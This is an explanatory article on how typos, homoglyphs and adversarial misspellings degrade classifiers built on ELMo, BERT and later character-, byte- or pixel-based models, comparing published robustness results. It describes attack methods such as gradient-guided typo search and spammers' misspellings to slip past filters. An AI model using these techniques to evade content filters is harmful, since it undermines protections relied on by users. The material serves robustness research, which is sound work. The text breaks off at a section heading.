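# How typos and disguised spellings affect classifiers built on ELMo, BERT and other pretrained embeddings

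## How ELMo and BERT turn spelling into input

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review or "spam" for an email. Many classifiers are built on a pretrained language model, a neural network trained on a large body of unlabelled text to predict words from their surroundings. Two such models published in 2018 influenced many later ones. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington published ELMo in February, and Google published BERT in October. Both turn each word or word fragment into a contextual embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word itself.

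A classifier built on pretrained embeddings can change its prediction when one letter of its input changes. The misspelling may be accidental or deliberate. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) give the example of spammers, who misspell words just enough to get past a filter while keeping the message clear to the recipient.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why misspellings affect some models more than others: the unit of text the model takes in (characters, fragments or whole words), the number of distinct misspellings an adversary can choose from, and whether its training data included misspelled text. Most experiments that compare ELMo and BERT directly date from 2019 to 2021, and far larger models have since overtaken both. The larger models still split text into fragments before processing it, though,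 and *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) traces differences among 18 of them to how they split it.

### One wrong letter, four kinds of input

In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) changed "inspire" to "inspird" in a film-review sentence containing the words "a subject like this should inspire reaction in its audience". Most people would not notice the error.

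A classifier with a plain word list has no entry for "inspird". It fills the gap with a stand-in for "unknown word", and whatever "inspire" contributed to the verdict is gone. fastText, a method from 2016, builds a vector for "inspird" out of short runs of letters, most of which also occur in "inspire". ELMo receives the letters themselves, six of the seven unchanged. BERT's tokenizer, the program that prepares its input, cuts the string into `ins`, `##pi` and `##rd`, which have nothing in common with the correct spelling's input. (The `##` marks a fragment that continues a word.)

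### The classifier on top

With any input layer, a small additional network takes the pretrained model's vectors and computes a score for each label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The small network starts from random weights and learns from examples that people have labelled.

When training a classifier, developers can either freeze the pretrained model, so that its millions of weights stay fixed and it only supplies vectors, or fine-tune it, so that training on the labelled examples adjusts every weight in both the model and the classifier.

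ELMo's weights are usually frozen. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, the paper that introduced ELMo, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) fixed the weights and fed the model's vectors into a separate network for each task. In most cases, they trained ELMo for one more pass over the task's text, without the labels, before freezing it.

BERT is usually fine-tuned. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts a special marker at the front of every input and treats the final vector at that position, C, as a summary of the text. The classifier is a single matrix W with one row per label, and the label probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ). Each vector in the smaller version of BERT has 768 numbers, so a two-label classifier adds 1,536 weights to a network of 110 million. Fine-tuning changes all of them together.

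Both models can be used frozen or fine-tuned, and Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) tested each both ways in *To Tune or Not to Tune?* On two-way sentiment classification, the choice made little difference. ELMo scored 91.8 per cent frozen and 91.2 fine-tuned, while BERT scored 93.0 frozen and 93.5 fine-tuned. On tasks that compare two sentences, fine-tuning lowered ELMo's scores by up to about three points and raised BERT's by up to 6.7. ELMo was also difficult to fine-tune and needed careful settings.

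Published comparisons of ELMo and BERT are harder to interpret because they often use a frozen ELMo and a fine-tuned BERT, so the models differ in training as well as in whether they read characters or word fragments. They can also differ in size. For example, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested an ELMo model with 93.6 million parameters and a BERT model with 340 million.

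### Word tables and character n-grams

The simplest input layer is a lookup table. Its designer fixes a vocabulary, typically the words that occur often enough in the training text, and training gives each word a vector. All other strings share one unknown-word token, so "inspird", "insprie" and "xqzt" are the same input to the model. A typo therefore usually turns a word into this token, though it occasionally produces another word in the vocabulary, as when "from" becomes "form".

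In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) presented fastText, a method for producing usable vectors for rare and unseen words, especially in languages such as Finnish and Turkish, where one word takes many forms. FastText adds a mark at each end of a word and collects every run of three to six characters, called character n-grams. For "where", the runs of three are `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`, and the whole word `<where>` is also included (example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). The end marks distinguish the `her` inside "where" from the word "her", which is `<her>`.

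Each n-gram g has a learned vector z(g), and the vector of a word w is their sum:

v(w) = Σ z(g), over all n-grams g in w

An unseen word has no whole-word item, so its sum runs over the n-grams alone.

The damage from a typo can be measured by counting the n-grams it changes. With its end marks, "inspire" has nine characters and 22 n-grams. Changing the final e to d alters the eight n-grams that contain that letter and leaves 14 intact. Replacing the p, in the middle of the word, would leave only six. Because a fastText vector is the same in every sentence, a classifier cannot use the neighbouring words to offset a typo until a later layer combines their vectors.

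### ELMo's character CNN

ELMo also starts from letters, but it learns which patterns of letters to detect, using a character CNN (convolutional neural network). Peters, Neumann and their co-authors give the CNN's overall dimensions in the original ELMo paper. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020), which puts the same component into a BERT, gives the inner dimensions. The CNN works in five steps.

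1. The module spells a word out as bytes, the codes in which computers store text, up to a limit of 50. The 256 possible bytes and a few special symbols make an alphabet of 263.
2. Each symbol has a learned vector of 16 numbers, so the word becomes a row of such vectors.
3. Filters slide along the row. A filter of width three multiplies its weights with three neighbouring characters at a time and produces one response per position. Max-pooling then keeps the filter's strongest response and discards the rest, along with any record of where in the word it occurred. There are 32 filters of width one, 32 of width two, 64 of width three, 128 of width four, 256 of width five, 512 of width six and 1,024 of width seven, which makes 2,048 numbers for any word, long or short.
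4. Two highway layers process the result. A highway layer computes a transformed version of its input and blends it with the original, y = g·f(x) + (1 − g)·x, where the network learns how large the gate g should be for each number.
5. A linear projection compresses the 2,048 numbers to 512.

Half of the CNN's filters span seven characters, the full length of "inspire", so the CNN processes words less letter by letter than its name suggests. Even so, a wrong letter can leave many of the 2,048 filter responses unchanged.

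Up to this point the vector ignores context. Context comes from two layers of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which move through a sentence one word at a time and carry a running memory. One set moves forward and learns to predict each word from the words before it. The other moves backward and predicts each word from those after it. Training raises the sum of both predictions' log-probabilities,

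Σ [ log p(tₖ | t₁ … tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁ … t_N) ],

over the words t₁ to t_N of each sentence. Each LSTM layer has 4,096 units and a projection to 512 numbers in each direction. Peters and colleagues trained the model for ten passes over a corpus of about 30 million sentences.

ELMo's output for word k is a weighted mixture of three layers:

ELMoₖ = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Here h₀ is the character CNN's vector, h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two LSTM layers, and the weights s add up to one. The classifier learns the weights and the scale γ from its labelled examples, while the CNN and LSTM layers stay frozen. Spelling therefore affects the classifier's input both directly, through h₀, and through the LSTM layers, which also take neighbouring words into account.

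### BERT's WordPiece

A tokenizer called WordPiece converts text into the input BERT receives, which consists of subword tokens rather than letters. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. The tokenizer first splits the text at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, removes it, and repeats the search on what is left. Entries that can only continue a word are marked with `##`.

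Sun and colleagues print BERT's tokens for the word "adversarial", and the search that leads to them runs as follows.

| Letters left | Tried and not in the vocabulary | Longest match |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial | `adversarial`, `adversaria`, and so on down to `adv` | `ad` |
| versarial | `##versarial`, and so on down to `##versa` | `##vers` |
| arial | `##arial` | `##aria` |
| l | none | `##l` |

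The search is greedy, so once it has cut off `ad`, it never goes back to check whether a different first piece would have given a better result overall. In a toy vocabulary from Song and colleagues, "abcdz" splits into `a`, `##b`, `##c` and `##dz`, but "abcd" leaves a final d that no entry covers, so the whole word becomes the unknown-word token, including the parts that did match. With BERT's real vocabulary this is rare for ordinary letters, since single letters are entries too, but a character from outside the vocabulary has the same effect.

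The matching does not depend on meaning. The pieces sometimes make sense anyway, as when "communicates" splits into `communicate` and `##s` in *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020). Often they do not. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) gives the example of "hitchhiking", which becomes `hitch`, `##hi` and `##king`, where the last piece is unrelated to the word "king". A change of spelling can cause re-segmentation that replaces every piece at once, as it did with "inspird".

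Each token then gets a learned vector, to which BERT adds one vector for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to. The sums enter a stack of 12 Transformer layers (24 in the larger version), where each token's vector can take in information from all the others. Devlin and colleagues pretrained the stack by selecting 15 per cent of the tokens, hiding most of those, and training the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides.

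Later models vary the input unit:

- RoBERTa, a retrained BERT, uses byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair with the highest priority.
- XLNet and ALBERT use SentencePiece, which in their case picks the most probable split of the text under a table of piece probabilities.
- CANINE takes in characters and ByT5 takes in bytes, with no vocabulary of fragments at all.

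### Kinds of misspelling

Experiments mostly use the same few kinds of error. In the table below, the first five examples come from Moradi and Samwald, and the scrambled words come from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017). The last example comes from Sperduti and Moreo's survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

| Error | Correct | Misspelled |
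|---|---|---|
| Insertion of a letter | first | firsdt |
| Deletion of a letter | discovered | discovred |
| Swap of two neighbours | language | lnaguage |
| Keyboard substitution (an adjacent key) | Minister | Monister |
| Repeated letter | hearts | heartts |
| Scrambling, with or without fixed end letters | noise | nisoe, iones |
| Lookalike character | closed | cl0sed |

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. The zero in "cl0sed" is a loose example. A stricter one is the Greek letter omicron, which most readers could not tell from a Latin o on screen. ELMo's module receives two bytes for the omicron instead of one for the o.

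Some errors change the input to one model but not another. Moradi and Samwald also test changes of upper and lower case, using the version of BERT that preserves case. The more common uncased version converts everything to lower case first, so the same test would not have changed its input.

### Random noise and chosen edits

The same list of errors can serve two different kinds of experiment. In one, the experimenter adds random noise, placing errors without regard to the model's answer, to imitate typing mistakes. Kumar and colleagues replace a fixed percentage of characters with neighbouring keys, so that d becomes e, s, x, c, f or r. They did this before dividing their data into training and test sets, so their classifiers had been trained on noisy text. Tao and colleagues replace each character with a random one with probability ε, up to 0.5. Even if only 5 per cent of characters are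 wrong, about 23 per cent of five-letter words contain an error, and at 10 per cent, about 41 per cent do.

In the other experiment, an adversary looks for a spelling error that makes the classifier fail. Pruthi and colleagues allow swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard substitutions, but only inside words of at least four letters, and never in very common words such as "the". They base these limits on psychological studies in which people could still read words whose inner letters were jumbled. The adversary tries every permitted edit on a sentence until the label flips. To make two edits, it keeps the one that most reduced the model's confidence, then searches the remaining words for a second.

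A typo's effect on accuracy depends on which word is misspelled. In the experiment that produced "inspird", Sun and colleagues ranked the words of each sentence by gradient, a measure of how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in a word's vector. BERT classified 92.9 per cent of the clean sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.0 per cent with one typo in the word with the largest gradient, 86.1 per cent with one in a random word, and 91.7 per cent with one in the word with the smallest gradient.

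The middle figure comes from typos that are only partly random. The published algorithm tries several typos on the word it has picked and keeps the most damaging one. That would explain why accuracy in the "random" condition fell to 39.3 per cent after ten typos, well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing between two labels.

People who misspell a word deliberately don't always choose the edit for its effect on a classifier. Sperduti and Moreo mention the writer who stretches "wow" to a dozen letters for emphasis. That writer has no classifier in mind, so when testing models the misspelling belongs with random noise. A spammer who writes "cl0sed" falls in between, because the spammer wants to defeat a filter but may not be able to test the message against it first.

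### Three scores

Researchers report the harm in three ways. Points lost is clean accuracy (accuracy on the unaltered test set) minus accuracy on the noisy text. Retention is accuracy on the noisy text divided by clean accuracy. Tao and colleagues compute the same ratio for other measures of quality, and they sum up its decline as the noise rate ε rises with a curve,

retention(ε) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A),

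in which a larger k means a faster fall. With A at 1 and k at 7, for example, a model keeps about half of its clean score when a tenth of the characters are wrong.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test items that the classifier still gets right after the adversary's best permitted edit. Pruthi and colleagues write it as

R = E [ min 1(C(s′) = y) ],

where s′ ranges over all permitted misspellings of a sentence s, C(s′) is the classifier's label and y the correct one. The expression in the round brackets counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, a single successful misspelling among hundreds is enough to lose the sentence.

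The scores can disagree about the same pair of models. Take two invented classifiers, on a task with several labels:

| | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% | A |
| Accuracy with random typos | 75% | 48% | A |
| Points lost | 15 | 12 | B |
| Retention | 83% | 80% | A |
| Accuracy under attack | 30% | 36% | B |

The same four accuracies make B more robust when measured by points lost, but A more robust when measured by retention. Whichever measure is used, A is the better choice if ordinary typos are the only concern, since its accuracy is 75 per cent and B's is 48. Against a determined adversary, B is better, though both models do badly.

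Each score can mislead. Points lost can make weak models look better because they have less to lose. Retention corrects for that but doesn't account for guessing. On a two-label task, a model that drops from 90 per cent to 50 retains 56 per cent of its score while doing no better than random guessing. Accuracy under attack depends on which edits the rules permit and how thoroughly the adversary searches. Pruthi and colleagues note that their search for two or more edits takes shortcuts and can miss the worst combination, so the true accuracy under attack may be lower than they report.

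## The case that character-based embeddings lose less accuracy

Most of the letters in a misspelled word are still correct, and a model that builds a word's vector from its letters can use them. "Wondwrful" begins and ends like "wonderful", so its vector should be close to that of "wonderful" even if the misspelling never appeared in the training text. A model that looks up vectors for whole strings or fragments may not place the two close together, as BERT's treatment of "inspird" showed.

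On this view, ELMo should lose less accuracy than BERT when words are misspelled, but should have no such advantage for other errors, such as missing or misplaced words. The advantage should also remain when two models differ only in their input layer.

### What a wrong letter does to a character CNN

The effect of an error on ELMo's character CNN depends on how many of each filter's stopping places, or windows, include the wrong letter.

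The word "wonderful" has nine letters, and ELMo adds a marker at each end, written here as `<` and `>`, for a total of 11 symbols. (ELMo also adds blank padding after the end marker, which this count ignores.) A filter of width three has nine windows: `<wo`, `won`, `ond`, `nde`, `der`, `erf`, `rfu`, `ful` and `ul>`. If a typist hits w instead of e, three of them change and six stay the same. A filter of width seven has only five windows, from `<wonder` to `derful>`, and all five change because they all contain the e.

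| Filter width | Number of filters | Windows in the word | Windows with the middle letter | Windows with the last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 128 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 256 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 512 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The protection is partial and depends a great deal on where the error falls. Of the 2,048 filters, 1,536 are six or seven characters wide, and an error in the middle of a nine-letter word falls in every one of their windows. If the last letter is wrong instead, every filter still has at least three windows without the error.

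Even a filter with clean windows can change its output. The output stays the same only if the strongest response came from an untouched window and no altered window now exceeds it. Suppose, as a rough model, that the responses were independent random numbers. For a filter with n windows, k of which contain the wrong letter, the output would survive with probability

(n − k) / (n + k),

because the largest of the n old and k new responses would have to fall in one of the n − k untouched windows. For width three and the middle letter, that is 6/12, or one half. Added up over all the filters, about 165 of the 2,048 outputs would survive a wrong middle letter and about 1,000 would survive a wrong last letter.

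The outputs that do change need not change much. Before pooling, the response of a width-seven filter is a sum with one term per character,

response = b + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w₇·x₇,

where xᵢ is the vector of the i-th character in the window, wᵢ holds the filter's weights for that place, and b is a constant. One wrong letter replaces one term and leaves six. How far the word's final vector moves depends on the learned weights, so only experiments can settle the matter. But a lookup table has nothing comparable, since nothing in its arithmetic ties the vector of one entry to the vector of another.

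The damage also depends on the kind of error. Max-pooling discards position, so an extra letter shifts the rest of the word but does not change the windows entirely before or after it. Of the nine width-three windows in "wonderful", doubling an inner letter destroys one, inserting a new letter destroys two, replacing or deleting a letter destroys three, and swapping two neighbouring letters destroys four.

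### ELMo against three larger models

In 2021, Moradi and Samwald compared ELMo with the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on five tasks. The models had to sort questions into 50 types, judge the sentiment of film reviews, find names of people, places and organisations in news stories (named-entity recognition), score the similarity of two texts, and pick out sentences that answer a question. They added no noise to the training text. At test time, they applied seven kinds of character error, one kind at a time: insertions, deletions, keyboard substitutions, swaps, repeated letters, common misspellings from Wikipedia's list, and changes of case. In the main results, each text contains at most one error.

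People had little trouble with the altered texts. Twenty volunteers compared samples with the originals, and they judged 94 per cent understandable and unchanged in meaning. (The samples also included a few mild word-level changes, such as a repeated word.)

On question classification, the seven errors lowered accuracy by an average of 8.8 points for ELMo, 15.8 for BERT, 16.6 for XLNet and 17.1 for RoBERTa. ELMo also had the smallest average loss on the other four tasks.

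ELMo also had the lowest clean score on all five tasks, and comparing only points lost can make a model with a low starting score look better than it is. The table below therefore also gives the average of the seven noisy scores for each task. Each cell lists BERT's figure first, then ELMo's.

| Task | Clean score | Score with one character error | Points lost to character errors | Points lost to word errors |
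|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question classification | 90.4 / 84.8 | 74.5 / 75.9 | 15.8 / 8.8 | 8.8 / 7.3 |
| Sentiment | 92.2 / 87.6 | 74.7 / 76.4 | 17.4 / 11.2 | 11.0 / 11.2 |
| Named-entity recognition | 92.6 / 90.2 | 80.4 / 79.9 | 12.2 / 10.2 | 10.8 / 11.3 |
| Text similarity | 82.5 / 80.7 | 72.6 / 71.5 | 9.8 / 9.2 | 10.0 / 10.2 |
| Question answering | 91.6 / 85.5 | 79.3 / 77.6 | 12.2 / 7.8 | 8.8 / 7.5 |

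On noisy text, ELMo scored higher than BERT on question classification and sentiment but lower on the other three tasks. Its lead on question classification was 1.4 points, or about seven of the 500 test questions. Noisy accuracy alone therefore gave little reason to prefer ELMo. However, ELMo kept a larger share of its clean score on every task, between 87 and 91 per cent, compared with between 81 and 88 per cent for BERT.

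If ELMo lost less than BERT only because it started from a lower score, it should also lose less when the damage has nothing to do with spelling. Moradi and Samwald ran seven word-level tests, which deleted, repeated or reordered words, substituted synonyms, added or removed negations, and changed the number or tense of verbs. Averaged over the five tasks, ELMo lost 4.0 points fewer than BERT to character errors but only 0.4 fewer to word errors, and on three tasks it lost slightly more to word errors.

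One of the word-level tests, reordering, puts ELMo at a disadvantage because its LSTMs handle scrambled word order poorly. Reordering cut ELMo's question-classification score to 62.9, while BERT still scored 74.5. Without that test, ELMo's average advantage on word errors rises to 0.9 points, still far short of 4.0. ELMo's lower starting score therefore explains some of its smaller loss from misspellings, but probably not most of it. In 2026, Tao and colleagues found a similar split among newer models, with very different architectures declining at nearly the same rate under word-level noise but at different rates under character noise.

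The harm from each error type partly matches the number of character windows it destroys. On the three tasks where ELMo's advantage was largest (question classification, sentiment and question answering), insertions hurt ELMo the least of the five basic typing errors and keyboard substitutions hurt it the most, with a gap of 3.5 to 5.7 points. For BERT, the same gap was never more than 1.6 points. This is roughly what we would expect if ELMo's input layer preserves undamaged stretches of a word, since an insertion destroys fewer windows than a substitution. But swaps hurt ELMo less than substitutions did, even though a swap destroys more windows than either of the other two errors. On the other two tasks, deletions were the most harmful of the five.

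This explanation works less well for changes of case. On question classification, BERT lost 12.1 points from these changes and ELMo only 4.0. Some of them capitalise a whole word, and "OCTOPUS" shares no bytes with "octopus", so a character CNN receives none of the original letters. ELMo presumably learned which capital and lowercase letters correspond from capitalised words in its training text. Its advantage would then come from training exposure, helped by an input layer in which every capitalised word trains the embeddings of the same 26 capital letters.

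ELMo's lead shrank on some tasks as the number of errors grew. With up to four errors per text, BERT's loss on sentiment rose from 17.4 to 21.3 points and ELMo's from 11.2 to 17.5, so BERT again scored higher, 70.9 to 70.1. ELMo stayed slightly ahead on question classification.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the input unit, because BERT also had more than three times as many parameters as ELMo and used Transformer layers instead of LSTMs.

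The sentiment scores also seem too high for the dataset described. Moradi and Samwald describe film reviews with five labels, from very negative to very positive, and list the dataset sizes of the five-label version. Yet their four models scored between 87.6 and 94.0 per cent, which is typical of the much easier two-label version. Peters and colleagues reported 54.7 per cent for an ELMo-based classifier on five labels. Moradi and Samwald tested all four models on the same data, so the ranking may hold whichever version they used, but the sentiment row deserves less weight than the others.

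The size of the losses is also odd. Sun and colleagues' BERT lost 6.8 points on film reviews to one typo in a random word, even though they picked the most damaging of several typos. Moradi and Samwald did not select errors this way, yet their larger BERT lost at least 13.9 points to every kind of error. Nothing obvious in the two set-ups explains the difference.

### ELMo's input layer inside BERT

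A fairer test would change only the input layer. El Boukkouri and colleagues came close to this in 2020 with CharacterBERT, which keeps BERT's 12 Transformer layers but replaces the WordPiece table with ELMo's character CNN. They trained each CharacterBERT and a corresponding BERT on the same text with the same settings. CharacterBERT has 104.6 million parameters, close to BERT's 109.5 million.

Both models were pretrained on Wikipedia and other web text, then on clinical notes and abstracts of biomedical articles. The noise test used MedNLI, a set of medical sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. At a noise level of 40 per cent, each word had a 40 per cent chance of receiving one error: an added, removed or replaced character, or a swap of two neighbouring characters.

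On clean text, CharacterBERT beat BERT by less than one point of F1 (a score that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds). When El Boukkouri and colleagues added 40 per cent noise to the test set alone, the lead was about five points. When they added noise to the training data too, both models handled misspellings better, and CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

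This is better evidence than the comparison of ELMo with BERT-large. The models started almost level, so a low starting point can't explain the smaller loss. The difference between LSTMs and Transformers can't explain it either. But the gain is modest given that two words in five contained an error, and it comes from one task in a specialised field.

The medical setting may have favoured CharacterBERT, because both versions of BERT used a general-purpose WordPiece vocabulary that suits medical language badly. It splits "choledocholithiasis", a word for gallstones in the bile duct, into `cho`, `led`, `och`, `oli`, `thi`, `asi` and `s`, while a vocabulary built from medical text needs only two pieces. El Boukkouri and colleagues did not run the noise test with a medical vocabulary, so we can't tell from their result how much of the gap one would have closed.

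The pretraining also differed in that BERT learned to predict hidden word fragments, while CharacterBERT learned to predict whole words from a list of the 100,000 most frequent. Partly for that reason, CharacterBERT took 55 hours to pretrain, compared with 26.5 for BERT. Once trained, CharacterBERT was slightly faster on most of the medical tasks.

CharacterBERT combines two changes that could each help with typos. It composes vectors from letters, and it gives every word one vector, so a typo can't break a word into more pieces. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) separates these changes by comparing two language models that both use GPT-2's tokenizer. One model has an ordinary learned vector for each token. The other derives each token's vector from its bytes and their positions, so tokens with similar spellings have similar vectors. Both models therefore split a misspelled word into the same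 tokens, and typos lengthened the input by 8 per cent on average.

The test used 110 pairs of prompts that differed only by one letter substitution or swap in an important word. The byte-based model was more likely to predict the same next token for both prompts in a pair, and it did better on every other overall measure of stability. Building vectors from spelling therefore seems to help even when the tokenizer has already split the word. The result is tentative because the test used only one trained copy of each model and measured next-word prediction rather than classification.

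### Newer models that work from characters, bytes or pixels

Researchers have since built much larger models on a plan similar to ELMo's. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) split text at spaces and use a small Transformer to turn each word's bytes into one vector. A larger Transformer processes these vectors, and another small one spells out the next word. The researchers compared this design with a conventional model that used a vocabulary of 64,000 subword tokens, training both kinds on the same text with the same amount of computation, at sizes of up to 7 billion parameters.

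When Neitemeier and colleagues altered a tenth of the characters in each word, the character-based model lost less accuracy than the subword model. With the whole text in capitals, it lost about a third as much. ELMo had also lost less accuracy when case changed. A lower starting accuracy again can't explain the character-based model's smaller losses, because the two designs performed about equally well on clean text. But the newer comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input unit either. The researchers matched the two designs on computation, which left the character-based model with more parameters and a larger main Transformer. It also has a small Transformer at each end, which the subword model lacks.

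A model can be more robust to altered text than its rivals and still score poorly on it. In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), all the byte-level models withstood altered text better than a subword Transformer with the same data and computing budget, and none of them had trained on deliberately noisy text. The test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. One of the byte-level models, SpaceByte++, scored 55.7 per cent on clean text and 54.0 per cent on text in capitals, but only 30.9 per cent with characters missing and 29.3 per cent with characters repeated.

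Korean groups its letters, called jamo, into blocks of one syllable each, so a model can take in jamo, syllable blocks or longer subword fragments. *KOMBO* (2026) compares such models on sentence pairs with typo rates from zero to 40 per cent. Accuracy fell steeply for the subword models and gradually for most of those that used blocks or jamo. *TokSuite* (2025) similarly found that typos tended to do more harm with subword tokenizers that keep familiar words whole than with those that cut words into small pieces.

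A model that reads text as an image can also benefit from the undamaged part of a word. PIXEL cuts the image into small patches, so a typo changes a few patches and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, fine-tuned PIXEL and BERT on 24,000 clean examples per task and then simulated typing mistakes. At a typo rate of 40 per cent, BERT lost 20.4 per cent of its clean accuracy on film-review sentiment, while PIXEL lost 3.5 per cent. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, BERT lost 23.7 per cent and PIXEL lost 7.2 per cent.

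PIXEL is less accurate than BERT on clean text. In a related experiment in the same paper, it reached 85.9 per cent on sentiment and BERT reached 92.3. If those starting points carry over to the typo test, PIXEL would have ended at about 83 per cent and BERT at about 73. PIXEL was also hard to train. At one common learning rate, all ten of BERT's training runs on the sentence-pair task succeeded and all ten of PIXEL's failed. Tang and colleagues point out that the two models differ in architecture and training objective as well as in input, and they don't claim to have isolated the cause of PIXEL's robustness.

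### Comparisons that favour subword models, or neither

Some comparisons give character-based models less support. *Models in the Wild* (Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues, 2019) introduced WildNLP, a framework for testing models on text with simulated keyboard errors, misspellings and other everyday errors. It compared newer embeddings such as ELMo and BERT with older ones that give a word the same vector in every sentence, using question answering, sentence-pair inference, named-entity recognition and sentiment analysis. The newer embeddings helped, but high accuracy on clean text did not guarantee robustness. This supports contextual embeddings in general but doesn't show that reading characters is better than reading word fragments, because the newer group includes both ELMo, which reads characters, and BERT, which reads fragments.

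Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that BERT was more robust than a system that used ELMo's embeddings, the opposite of Moradi and Samwald's conclusion. They tested models that answer questions about a paragraph by marking the answer in its text. Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the paragraph's characters with homoglyphs but left the answer unchanged. On SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a large BERT made fewer errors than the ELMo system.

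That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the two models are not directly comparable. They also counted total errors rather than just those the homoglyphs added, which favours whichever model is better at answering questions without homoglyphs.

The result is still a useful warning about the limits of a character CNN. If a quarter of all characters change at random, only about 13 per cent of seven-character windows stay intact (0.75⁷ ≈ 0.13), so ELMo's widest filters would have very little undamaged text to respond to. The argument for character-based embeddings assumes that most of a word survives, so it doesn't apply to damage this heavy.

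Character-based models do not always have a clear advantage under moderate noise either. *On Checking Robustness on Named Entity Recognition with Pre-trained Transformers Models* (García-Pablos, Mandravickaitė and Veršinskienė, 2023) compared the character-based CANINE with two subword models, mBERT (a multilingual BERT) and mDeBERTa. All three have 12 main Transformer layers and were trained on multilingual text. The task was to find names in English, Spanish and Dutch news and in WNUT17, a collection of English social-media posts and comments.

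The added noise changed the capitalisation of about 10 per cent of words and doubled, removed, replaced or swapped a single character in about 5 per cent. The table gives the F1 points that each model lost to each type of noise, and its final score with both. Each cell lists CANINE, mBERT and mDeBERTa, in that order.

| Dataset | Lost to capitalisation | Lost to character edits | Final score with both |
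|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 0.6 / 2.9 / 2.3 | 1.1 / 2.0 / 1.8 | 87.8 / 85.5 / 83.3 |
| Spanish news | 1.3 / 4.5 / 1.8 | 0.8 / 1.6 / 1.4 | 83.5 / 80.1 / 84.6 |
| Dutch news | 3.1 / 6.4 / 3.4 | 2.1 / 3.3 / 2.5 | 81.8 / 81.3 / 86.6 |
| Social media (WNUT17) | 4.2 / 6.0 / 4.1 | 5.5 / 4.6 / 3.9 | 33.2 / 35.2 / 41.6 |

García-Pablos and colleagues conclude that CANINE seems more robust, and on the news datasets its score fell least under each form of noise. But most of its advantage over mBERT came from the capitalisation noise. With character edits alone, its advantage on news was 0.4 to 1.2 points, while scores typically varied by about 0.4 points between training runs. On social media, character edits lowered CANINE's score more than either subword model's. With both forms of noise together, CANINE had the highest score only on English news.

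Each model was trained on text with the same kind of noise as its test set, so these figures don't directly test how models cope with unexpected typos. A subword model trained on misspellings can learn what some of the resulting fragments mean, which would shrink any advantage CANINE gets from taking characters as input.

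## The case that subword tokenization causes BERT's weakness

CharacterBERT was more robust to misspellings than a BERT trained on the same text, which suggests that BERT's input layer is at least part of the cause. The usual explanation is that WordPiece has no entry for most misspelled words, so it replaces a token that BERT has learned well with several that have little to do with the word. If so, a typo that leaves most of a word's tokens in place should do less harm than one that replaces them all.

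### How a typo changes the tokens

Kumar and colleagues give an example from a film review: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". After they replaced 5 per cent of the characters with those on neighbouring keys, four of the 12 words were misspelled, including "nature", which became "natuee".

WordPiece has no entry for `natuee`, `natue` or `natu`, so it starts with `nat`. From the remaining letters it takes `##ue` and then `##e`.

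| Correct word | Misspelled | Tokens after the typo |
|---|---|---|
| its | 8ts | `8`, `##ts` |
| and | abd | `abd` |
| rather | rathee | `rat`, `##hee` |
| nature | natuee | `nat`, `##ue`, `##e` |

Each of the four correct words has its own token. So does "abd", so a typo can also swap one whole-word token for another.

Unless its training text included this particular typo, BERT had no occasion to learn that `nat`, `##ue`, `##e` stands for "nature". WordPiece always takes the longest match, so the correct spelling always produced the single token `nature`. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody could work out the meaning of "nature" from these pieces, because a "nat" is a supporter of national independence. That argument reads too much into a fragment, since BERT learned its vector for `nat` from all the other words in its training text that WordPiece cut that way, whatever they meant.

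Typos also lengthen the input. The example grows from 13 tokens to 17, and "human" moves from twelfth place to fourteenth, so BERT adds a different position vector to it even though its spelling hasn't changed. Tang and colleagues tested typo rates of up to 40 per cent. At that rate, BERT's input was 29.8 per cent longer for film-review sentences and 29.1 per cent longer for sentence pairs, while the input to the image-based PIXEL was about 1 per cent shorter.

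### BERT's scores as typos increase

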